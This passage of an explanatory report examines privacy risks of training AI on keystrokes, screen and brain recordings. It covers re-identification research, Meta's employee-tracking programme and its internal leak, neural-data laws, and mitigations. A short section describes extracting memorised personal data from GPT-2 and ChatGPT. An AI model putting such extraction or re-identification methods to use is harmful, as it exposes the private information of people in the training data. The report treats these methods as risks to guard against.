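Language software often represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) compared ten sets of vectors learned from text, ten from behaviour and six from a group they call brain data. The behavioural sets came from tasks such as free association, in which people say the first words that a given word brings to mind. The brain group included sets based on fMRI, EEG and single-neuron recordings, and one based on eye movements during reading.

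The researchers then checked how well each set predicted 292 properties of words, such as how pleasant a word is and how early people learn it. Most of these properties are based on people's ratings or responses. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The median R² was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and −0.04 for the brain group.

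Behavioural data did well considering how little of it there was. The largest behavioural source was a set of 3.6 million free associations, which is tiny compared with the text used to build the other vectors. Combining text with free associations worked better than combining two text sources for several kinds of property. R² was 0.08 higher for dominance (how much control people feel they have over something), 0.07 for emotional intensity, 0.05 for pleasantness and 0.03 for social and moral relevance.

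Donoso hopes to find values and feelings in brain recordings. Here, researchers got some of that information by asking people for the first words that came to mind, which requires only a web page. The text vectors were an older type, though, and a current language model may already contain much of what the free associations added.

The poor result for brain data is less conclusive. Some of the brain sets covered fewer than 600 words, and people had heard or read those words in sentences, so the researchers had to estimate the response to each word by rough averaging. Hussain and colleagues warn against ruling out other kinds of brain data on this basis. Their results also give little support for training on gaze, since the eye-movement vectors were in the weakest group. None of the experiments in this section trained an agent on heart rate, skin conductance or other wristband signals.

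### Noise, differences between people and hours of recording

Santaniello and colleagues' classifiers failed on new people, while Moussa and Toneva's model transferred well, perhaps because the two teams measured different kinds of response. People who hear the same story probably have fairly similar responses in their brains' language regions, whereas their reactions to a failing game agent depend on whether they notice, understand or care. Some of Santaniello and colleagues' participants described watching the agents as "boring". A scanner also gives a much more detailed signal than a headband, but it is impractical for recording most people while they work.

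Replaying old recordings hides how much of a person's time reinforcement learning would need. In the July experiment, the arm took 150,000 steps per training run, and the decoder worked on two-second pieces of EEG. Recording a separate piece for each step would take 83 hours per run, and the researchers did five runs for each of the 12 people. A second model could learn from a labelled sample of steps and label the rest, but 10% to 30% of the labels it learned from would already be wrong.

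Decoding what someone is thinking is even harder than decoding whether they approve. *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings* (2025) describes a system that recovers language from brain recordings made without surgery. In an example its developers chose as representative, word errors equalled 84% of the number of words in the original text with MEG, 90% with fMRI, and 79% with both combined. The system recovered the general meaning better than the exact words. EEG, the only cheap and portable method of the three, gave the weakest results overall.

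Typing offers the clearest comparison between brain signals and behavioural data. Researchers at Meta trained a model to decode what people were typing from brain recordings, and with EEG it got about two-thirds of the characters wrong. Keystroke-logging software records the same characters almost perfectly and costs next to nothing. It doesn't record words that someone considered but never typed, which is the kind of information Donoso wants, but a decoder that gets most typed characters wrong is far from being able to recover those words.

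## What recordings of behaviour reveal about people

Recordings of people at a computer capture things they never meant to tell anyone, such as a sentence they typed and then deleted.

The recording of the employee's expense claim, for example, includes the subject lines of other emails in her inbox and the other transactions on that month's card statement. If she had written a guide to filing expenses, she would have left this out.

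People who publish text choose what to include and can read it through first, but someone recorded for eight hours a day can't realistically do either. The recording also contains habits that people rarely notice in themselves, such as how long they hold down each key, and some of these habits are distinctive enough to identify them.

### Recognising people by how they type and move

Some companies already use typing and mouse movements to check identity. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* names two of them, NeuroID and TypingDNA. The main typing measurements are how long someone holds each key and how long they wait before pressing the next.

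In *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics* (Killourhy and Maxion, 2009), 51 people typed the same password 400 times each. The best of 14 detectors had an equal error rate of 9.6%, meaning it wrongly rejected the real person 9.6% of the time and wrongly accepted someone else equally often. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2021) applied neural networks to ordinary sentences typed by 168,000 people on physical keyboards and 60,000 on touchscreens. The networks compared 50 keystrokes with a few earlier samples and reached equal error rates of 2.2% on physical keyboards and 9.2% on touchscreens.

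Those rates apply to checking whether a sample belongs to one particular person. Identifying an unknown typist among many people is harder. At a false match rate of 2.2%, searching a team of 50 would produce about one wrong match, while searching 100,000 people would produce about 2,200. Typing rhythm alone can therefore identify someone in a small group, but it can only narrow the list of candidates in a large one.

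Movements in virtual reality are more revealing. Headsets record the position of the head and both hands many times a second. Miller, Herrera and colleagues (2020), in *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video*, identified people among 511 participants with 95% accuracy, using less than five minutes of data per person. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. The model picked the right player from the whole group 94.33% of the time when given 100 seconds of new movement, and 73.20% of the time when given ten seconds.

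The players in Nair and colleagues' study were all doing the same thing, which makes their movements easier to compare. A model trained on a person's movements in a game might be worse at recognising that person washing up. Still, the result matters for robot training data, because motion-capture suits and gloves record similar information in more detail.

Egocentric video can also be used to identify the person wearing the camera, even if their face never appears. Hoshen and Peleg (2016), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, measured how the picture shook as people walked. From a few seconds of video, they identified the wearer with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 3% for random guessing. They tested small groups, and walking is more rhythmic than most of the household chores that robotics companies pay people to record.

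Brain recordings can be just as distinctive. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting* (2015), Finn, Shen and colleagues measured which brain regions tend to be active together in fMRI scans of 126 people. They matched two resting scans of the same person, taken on different days, with 93% to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 87% when the person was doing a task in at least one of the scans. In *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation* (2021), da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues tested 158 people with MEG. They could tell people apart from 30 seconds of recording, even when they compared recordings made weeks or months apart. Both teams used laboratory scanners, so their results don't show that a headset with a dozen sensors could pick one person out of thousands.

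### Inferring health, mood and personality

A recording can also contain clues about things the person has told nobody or doesn't know. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recordings can identify people, and it is often weaker still outside the laboratory.

Parkinson's disease affects fine control of the fingers. Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016), in *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease*, compared the typing of 85 people with and without early Parkinson's. Given one person from each group, their method scored the person with Parkinson's higher 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction With Keyboards*, repeated the test with ordinary typing at home, and the figure fell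 to 76%.

Signs of disease in recorded behaviour are useful as a prompt for a medical examination but a poor basis for judging an individual. Suppose 1% of 10,000 employees have a disease, and a test based on such recordings is right three-quarters of the time for both the ill and the healthy. It would flag 75 people who have the disease and 2,475 who don't, so an employer who acted on the results would mostly harm healthy people.

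Results on mood are less consistent. *How Is Your User Feeling?* (Hibbeln, Jenkins and colleagues, 2017) reported three small experiments in which people moved the mouse further and more slowly when upset, and these changes could be used to detect negative emotion with about 80% accuracy. *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues, 2021) recorded nearly 1,000 people online and found no reliable difference in mouse movement between those under high and low stress. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains phone and wristband data from 497 students, collected over four years. Existing methods for detecting depression from these data did little better than chance on groups they had not been trained on.

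Wearables do better with physical illness. In *Wearable sensor data and self-reported symptoms for COVID-19 detection*, Quer, Radin and colleagues (2021) used symptoms alone to rank an infected person above an uninfected one 71% of the time. Adding heart rate, sleep and activity data raised this to 80%, although only 54 of the people they analysed had tested positive.

Gaze carries a little information about personality. In *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (2018), Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues tracked the eyes of 42 people running an errand on a university campus. They used the recordings to predict whether each person scored low, medium or high on traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. For four of the five main traits, they were right 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

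Head and hand movements may reveal a wider range of facts. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users from Head and Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) asked 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, habits and health, and inferred more than 40 of these attributes from movement better than chance. That may be enough for an advertiser, who loses little by being wrong, but beating chance across a thousand people doesn't make the inference reliable for any one of them.

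### Why removing names is not enough

Developers often replace names in a dataset with random codes to hide participants' identities. This works poorly for behavioural data because a person's behaviour can identify them. Someone who wants to identify a participant needs only a second recording of that person, with a name attached, to compare with the first. The named recording could come from a company's login system, a public game replay or an old research dataset.

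A few ordinary facts can be enough to single someone out, without any analysis of rhythm or movement. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone location records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A screen recording contains many such facts, including meetings, file names and the people someone wrote to. It usually also contains the person's name, at the top of the emails they send.

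Removing names can also prevent people from seeing or deleting their own data. Paul and Sterling of Reuters report that Meta told its staff it couldn't look up or delete any individual's data because it had "dissociated" their recordings from identifying information. A colleague who came across an employee's messages might still recognise her immediately, even though she would be told that nobody could find her recordings if she asked for them.

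### What a trained model may memorise

Deleting the recordings after training doesn't necessarily remove what was in them, because the model may have memorised some of it. A model trained on keystrokes can learn to predict ordinary words from patterns in everybody's typing, but it can't predict a random password this way. If the password has eight characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, guessing gives a loss of 8 × ln 94, or about 36, every time it appears. Memorising the password reduces this loss to almost zero, and an employee may type it hundreds of times.

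Experiments show that text models can reproduce personal information from their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 1,800 passages generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out as possible copies, 604 were confirmed to come from its training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a passage appears more often in the data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 10,000 memorised passages were recovered from ChatGPT for about $200.

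The risk that a computer-using agent will reproduce private text depends on what it learned to predict. Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 predicts only actions, so it could most easily reproduce text that people typed. Induction Labs' Photon-1 first learned to predict the next screen, which in principle lets it memorise what people were reading too. The risk also depends on how the keystrokes were obtained. Most websites display a password as a row of dots, so a model that labels online videos with keystrokes can't recover it, but logging software on the person's own computer records the real characters.

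### Meta records its own staff

Meta installed software of this second kind. In a memo on 21 April 2026, it told employees in the United States about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta said in the memo that the purpose was to improve AI models at tasks they do poorly, such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

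A day earlier, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta promised to use the recordings only to train models, not to assess performance. It mentioned safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not explain which content it would leave out.

Meta could have paid contractors, as other developers do, instead of recording its employees. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at a company meeting that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees are on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes his remarks from a recording that leaked in May. A better argument is that employees do real work, while contractors usually perform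 assigned tasks for the recording. It is less clear that Meta needed so much data to teach agents to use menus and shortcuts, since text-first agents were already scoring well on ordinary desktop tasks.

Meta employees immediately asked how to opt out. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth replied that they couldn't on a work laptop. When they pointed out that the software could observe Gmail, he suggested they avoid checking personal email at work. They also worried about exposing Meta users' private information. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and some of those who remained feared they were training their replacements.

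Staff organised a petition, and on 12 May they left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers, asking colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta employees protest against mouse tracking tech at US offices*). In the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, the organisers mainly objected that employees had not consented, that the software would inevitably collect health information and social security numbers, and that storing the data risked leaks. They added that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, although Bosworth had told staff that one had been done, and that some executives had been allowed to opt out.

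WIRED's figure for the number of signatures on the petition in May is more than 1,600. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* gives more than 1,500 in early June, and the reported total was more than 1,800 by September. The petition was open throughout, so most of the difference probably reflects when each outlet checked. According to Futurism, nearly 20,000 is the number of colleagues who saw one engineer's protest post, not the number who signed.

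### More data than employees expected

MCI recorded much more than menus. Paul and Sterling reported on 29 May that it collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured any email or direct message that someone outside the United States sent to an American colleague. Some employees complained that MCI had used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

One employee analysed the software's log files with help from Anthropic's Claude, and others repeated the analysis. She found that MCI also had access to code changes, web addresses, anything people copied and pasted, and the times their computers went to sleep and woke up, and that it stored this data unencrypted. She concluded that Meta could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the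 details. It said MCI focused on how people use computers, not on what was on their screens.

That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. An agent can't learn from mouse movements alone which cost code to choose. It needs the form, the receipt and perhaps last month's claim, so the most useful recordings are also the most invasive.

On 2 June, Meta began letting employees pause recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, Paul (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. AIChief's *Meta Curbs Employee Tracking & AI Tool*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, lists people who handle sensitive content, work remotely or have limited bandwidth among those eligible. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, wrote that the company remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard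 complaints about personal data, battery life and control. A pause helps employees only if they remember to use it before opening something private, and it does nothing for the people writing to them.

### The leak and the pause

Less than three weeks later, the data leaked inside the company, as the petitioners had warned it could. Kasriel said that Meta discovered the problem on 18 June and applied a fix within four hours, but that the fix didn't work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. On 22 June, an engineer warned colleagues that anyone at Meta could still read the data.

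WIRED found that the warning covered 45,000 tables in Meta's data warehouse. The tables included private conversations, transcriptions, the full text of prompts, and data on people and performance. The number of tables doesn't show how many people were affected, since one person's data could be in thousands of them. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), according to *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026).

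Meta paused the programme the same day. It said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, and one of the angriest employees quoted by Rollet and Dixit agreed that there was no sign of malicious access. Staff were more upset that Meta hadn't secured the data as promised. In WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, a former employee who had campaigned against MCI said that managers had "doubled down" when workers raised the risks.

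Bosworth admitted to staff on the day that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. In an interview filmed in late June and released in July, he said the data was "quite secure" and only a few people could reach it, but a researcher had put a processed version "in a place it wasn't supposed to go". Business Insider's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes* reports that he did not suspect foul play. If he is right, Meta controlled access to the original recordings but lost control of a copy. Training a model usually requires several processed copies, so access controls need to cover those as well as the original.

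Bosworth also offered a scientific reason for the wider opt-outs. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*, he said that MCI had been collecting too much of the same thing and that variety is far more useful to a model than volume. This agrees with the experiments on robots, where varied recordings helped more than extra hours in similar scenes. But Kasriel had attributed the change to employees' complaints in the memo and didn't mention variety. Bosworth also described an "infinite pause", whereas the memo allowed pauses of 30 minutes at a time. Perhaps he was counting repeated pauses or exemptions.

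### What has happened since June

In July, a lawsuit in California accused Meta of using keystroke and activity data, along with AI tools, to decide whom to lay off, according to The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, Meta either broke its promise to use MCI data only for training or used other monitoring data that the promise didn't cover.

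It is still unclear what Meta gained from the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting, says that a manager stated in July that Meta had not used them to train its latest models, while Bosworth told a town hall that they had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if Meta tested the data in smaller experiments. Kasriel said in June that Meta already had enough data to judge the tool's long-term value, but the company has published no results.

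The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta has not cancelled it and says participation would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The organisers want Meta to scrap it permanently. Bosworth said in a leaked recording from July that their campaign had made the company worse. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* cites a 19-point fall in employee-sentiment scores. Layoffs probably contributed to the fall, as well as the tracking.

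### People paid to be recorded

Contractors who record themselves at least know when the camera is on, and they are paid. OpenTrain AI pays $13 to $15 an hour for household video, but only for footage it approves. Someone who films for three hours at $15 and has one hour rejected earns $10 per hour of filming, and less once the time spent setting up the camera and uploading the files is counted.

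A contractor filming at home can turn down the work more easily than someone whose employer brings in the cameras. Factory workers in India often wear head-mounted cameras or smart glasses while folding and packing, according to Outlook Business. Their footage is valuable because it shows skilled people working at normal speed, but a worker who objects may risk their job. The same problem arose at Meta, where the people recorded were far better paid but couldn't opt out at first.

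Companies also monitor workers who produce other kinds of training data. More than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, in which Meta has a 49% stake. On 27 October, the privacy group NOYB filed complaints in four European countries, alleging that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and log their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*).

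DiPLab researcher Thomas Le Bonniec also described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone working 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. This pressure is bad for the workers and probably for the data, since a model that copies them also learns their shortcuts. Workers have little way to check what data the platform holds about them. Four asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none received an answer.

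### Bystanders

Even a well-paid volunteer can't consent for other people. Someone filming chores at home may record their children, a visitor or a neighbour's voice through the wall, and a shop worker with a head camera records every customer. Screen recordings also include other people. Meta told employees abroad that its software would capture their messages to American colleagues, and they could avoid this only if they stopped writing to those colleagues.

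Smart glasses make the problem worse because they look much like ordinary ones. Lebanon24's *70 شخصاً يقاضون ميتا بسبب نظاراتها الذكية* reports that more than 70 people are suing Meta over footage from its glasses. They allege that contractors in Kenya reviewed intimate recordings of them and their families, including scenes of people undressing and bathing, and that some of those filmed didn't know the camera was on. Meta intends to fight the case. It says that reviewing some interactions with its AI assistant helps improve its products, and that it takes steps to remove identifying information.

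If smart glasses become a source of robot training data, as Apple's EgoDex paper suggested, the wearers might agree to it, but most of the people they film would never be asked.

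## Which laws and safeguards protect recorded behaviour and brain data

If an employee hesitates before claiming a minibar charge on expenses, an EEG headset might detect her doubt from her brain activity, and software might infer it from a pause in her typing. California law treats the headset reading as sensitive "neural data", but the inference from her typing doesn't count as neural data, even though it reveals the same thing.

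### Neural data in US state law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. At least six states have added neural data to their own privacy laws. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the bills in California, Montana and Colorado passed unanimously or nearly so.

The definitions differ a lot. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. The table draws on Victory (2025), *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, for the first four states, Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026), and Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) for Vermont.

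| State | In force | What counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Only if someone uses them, or intends to, for identification |
| California | January 2025 | The same | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | The same, plus other data associated with neural activity | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate |
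| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Excludes signals from other nerves |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal other sensitive facts | Largely exempts data about employees and contractors |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Generally applies only above a minimum number of consumers |

Legislators find it difficult to define neural data. Nerves carry the signals that move a typist's fingers, so a broad enough definition would include every keystroke. California and Montana avoid this by excluding behaviour and its physical effects, but this also excludes conclusions about someone's mood drawn from their pupils or cursor movements. Delaware partly closes this gap. If software infers from someone's typing that they have Parkinson's disease, Delaware law treats the inference as sensitive data.

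Two of the laws may protect very little. Colorado's covers neural data only when it is used to identify people, which Victory notes is not how companies typically use it. Researchers can identify people from brain scans, but a company that trains a model to detect doubt is using the data for something else. Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law, which imposes duties on organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Read literally, the law might not apply to a company that only records EEG.

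### Collecting, selling and training

Most of these laws were written for headbands and apps, so it is often unclear how they apply to training a model. For example, California's stricter rules for sensitive data apply only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about a person. A developer could argue that the rules don't apply because it is teaching a model about people in general and not inferring anything about an individual.

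Vermont's test is stricter. A business needs consent, and its use of the data must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it collected them for. Cooley concludes that a company selling a meditation headband couldn't normally use its customers' EEG to train another company's model just because they had agreed to the collection. Training a model to improve the headband is easier to defend, especially since the law has an exception for internal product improvement (Future of Privacy Forum, *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, 2026). A company that recruits volunteers specifically to train AI has a simpler case, because training is the purpose they agreed to.

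Some laws now mention AI training directly. Vermont's privacy law requires transparency about using personal data to train large language models, according to Herzog's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* (2026). It is unclear whether that wording would cover an agent like FDM-1, which predicts key presses and mouse movements.

Limits on sales could matter more, since many developers buy their data. From January, Delaware will allow a business to sell sensitive data only if the consumer consents and the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service they asked for. Selling someone's EEG data to an AI developer would rarely meet both conditions. California's legislature passed a ban on selling sensitive personal information, but the governor vetoed it on 27 September (CalMatters, *AB 1542*, 2026).

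### Brain sensors at work

California's AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotional states. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) lists exceptions for safety and for some federal aviation and defence work. The safety exception should allow products like Hitachi's SmartCap, a headband described in CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) that monitors the alertness of truck drivers and miners.

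The ban on neural data depends on the source of the information and keeps California's exclusion for anything inferred from non-neural information, while the ban on inferring emotions depends on what the employer is trying to find out. The emotion ban therefore also applies to an AI tool that infers stress from typing. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) preserves, would also have banned inferences from how someone walks and let employees sue. The final law leaves enforcement to public officials, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation.

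AB 1883 has no exception for employees who consent. Encord's EEG trial took place in California. If a company ran a similar trial there next year on its own employees, with AI software collecting the signals, it could break the law even if everyone had volunteered. No court has yet decided whether a headset worn to produce training data is a surveillance tool, but AB 1883's definition includes any device that collects employees' data by means other than direct observation.

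### Illinois and the federal government

Individuals can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written notice and consent before a company collects fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, or scans of hand or face geometry. The list does not include typing rhythm or EEG, though software that measures hands in egocentric video might produce a scan of hand geometry. A bill, HB 2984, would add neural data but had not passed when Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* described it. The bill has the same exclusion for inferred data as California's law.

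The proposed federal MIND Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study neural data and recommend rules, but would not regulate companies directly. The study would also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate, making its scope broader than that of most state laws. Congress has not passed any such bill, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

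Meanwhile, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices case by case. In 2021, it made the photo app company Everalbum, which had misled its users, delete face-recognition models trained on their photos. A company that promises to use recordings only for research and then trains a commercial model on them would run a similar risk.

### European rules and UNESCO

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including training a model. It gives extra protection to "special categories", such as data about health, religion and trade union membership. Neural data is not itself a special category, but an EEG recording qualifies if, for example, it reveals something about health. Typing rhythm qualifies as biometric data if a company uses it to identify people. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data revealing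 a sensitive fact indirectly can also qualify, so a screen recording that shows an email from a clinic probably does.

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, considers consent unsuitable for most processing of employees' data because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but must show that the recording is necessary and that employees' rights don't outweigh those interests. Legitimate interests alone are not enough for special categories of data.

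The board also said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators can order a developer to delete a model it trained unlawfully.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does and doesn't require that it identify anyone. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban therefore covers emotions inferred from how someone types, but not from what they write. The Act counts surprise as an emotion, but not physical states such as fatigue.

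This ban restricts selling and using such systems, but not the research that comes before. A company could train a model to recognise surprise from volunteers' EEG, but couldn't sell it to European employers for monitoring staff.

In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that covers both neural data and non-neural data, such as eye movements, that are used to infer mental states. It also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. Its scope is more sensible than that of most of the state laws, but Neurotech Futures' *Models to Markets* notes that it is not legally binding.

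### An employer that records keystrokes

None of the neural data laws would have prevented Meta's programme, because keystrokes are behavioural rather than neural data. AB 1883 wouldn't prevent it either, unless an AI tool inferred employees' emotions from the recordings.

Some protection comes from more general laws. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but not to get their consent. California's consumer privacy law gives employees the right to see and delete their data, with exceptions. Newer state rules add notice, access and opt-out rights when a business uses automated systems to make important decisions about employees, according to Fisher Phillips (2025). Those rules would apply if an employer used the recordings to choose whom to lay off, but not if it only trained an agent to use drop-down menus.

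The same programme would be much harder to justify in the EU. The employer would have to explain why paid contractors couldn't supply the recordings, and would need to keep health information and other special categories of personal data out of them. European law could apply to part of Meta's data, because the software captured messages from colleagues abroad.

### A company that trains on volunteers' EEG

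American health privacy law gives these volunteers little protection. It covers neural data only when health plans, healthcare providers or certain companies that work with them hold it (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Federal research ethics rules apply mainly to federally funded studies.

A typical study could also be too small for state laws to cover. The main duties in Vermont's law apply once a business handles sensitive data from 3,000 of the state's consumers a year, and those in Delaware's generally apply at 10,000 consumers. A company that records a few people for many hours each, as Mineault and colleagues recommend, could build a very detailed dataset without reaching either threshold. If the company hires its participants as contractors, Delaware's exemption for work-related data might also apply.

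European law suits this case better. Volunteers who don't depend on the company can give valid consent if the company tells them specifically how it will use their data. They can withdraw that consent later, and the company then has to decide what to do with a model already trained on their data.

### Why old consent fits new models badly

Many developers reuse recordings from hospitals and laboratories instead of recruiting volunteers. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the patients' original consent can cover this reuse.

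Patients often consented to vague uses of their recordings, such as "future research". Hanley and colleagues point out that technology used to limit what those uses could be. A model needed labelled examples of what it was meant to detect, so recordings labelled "seizure" or "no seizure" mostly went into seizure detectors. A brain foundation model learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, and developers can later adapt it to almost any task.

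For example, a university might train such a model on old epilepsy recordings to help with diagnosis, then release it publicly. A surveillance company could use it to build a product that tracks employees' stress and attention. Neither the patients nor the university would have expected this, and the patients' consent form might not clearly forbid it.

Mixing datasets makes the problem worse. Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, trained a model on its own data and an archive from Temple University Hospital that includes more than 14,000 patients. Hospital patients and headset users agree to very different terms. A company with both kinds of data might also be able to work out that one of its customers had been in an epilepsy study, though nobody has demonstrated this with a brain foundation model.

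Hanley and colleagues propose several immediate safeguards:

- New consent forms should state that the data may train general-purpose models, including for commercial and non-medical uses.
- Developers should check the original terms of old datasets and avoid those that didn't anticipate such training, unless they get new authorisation or have a strong justification.
- A model trained on several datasets should follow the strictest terms attached to any of them.
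- Developers should test whether a model reveals who was in its training data, and offer controlled access instead of a public download when the risks are unclear.

Following the strictest terms is the most demanding of these, because one dataset limited to medical research would rule out commercial use of the whole model. Many companies would therefore leave that dataset out, which respects the patients' wishes but could make models less useful for the illnesses those patients had. Better consent forms are also limited, because someone can agree that a model may have unknown future uses but can't judge the risks of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

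### Is neural data really different?

Victory questions whether neural data should be a separate category. Someone's browsing history, or their heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech taken together, can reveal at least as much about their emotions as a brain recording. Singling out the nervous system also encourages the false belief that headsets can read minds. Victory suggests that legislators focus on the uses and outcomes they are worried about.

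The evidence so far supports this view. Typing can help to detect Parkinson's disease, while EEG decoders struggle to recover what someone has just typed. Timing is a better argument for giving brain data special treatment than people's limited control over what it reveals, since they can't control their pupils either. Few companies collect brain data on a large scale yet, so strict rules would disrupt few businesses now and would be harder to introduce once businesses depended on the data. That justifies protecting brain data early, but not leaving out behavioural data that reveals the same things.

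### Filtering and federated training

Developers can also reduce what they collect. Software on an employee's laptop can delete passwords, blur faces and skip private apps before it uploads anything. This takes few resources, but it can remove information the agent needs. If the filter blurs every name and amount on an expense claim, the agent can't learn which receipt goes with the claim. Filters also miss things. If one catches 99% of 10,000 private items, the other 100 are still uploaded.

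Filtering can work on brain signals too. In *User Identity Protection in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) altered EEG recordings to hide people's identities while keeping the data useful for its original task. Across seven datasets, software's average accuracy at identifying people fell from 70% to 21% or less. The altered recordings could still contain health information.

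Federated training keeps recordings on people's own devices. Each device downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters, which a server averages. Google tested this on its phone keyboard in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018). The federated model predicted people's next words better than one trained on a server, because it could learn from what people really typed. But the parameter changes can still reveal private data, and an ordinary laptop can't train a model with tens of billions of parameters on hours of screen video.

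### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a calculation, including a trained model. It does this by adding random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, the method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

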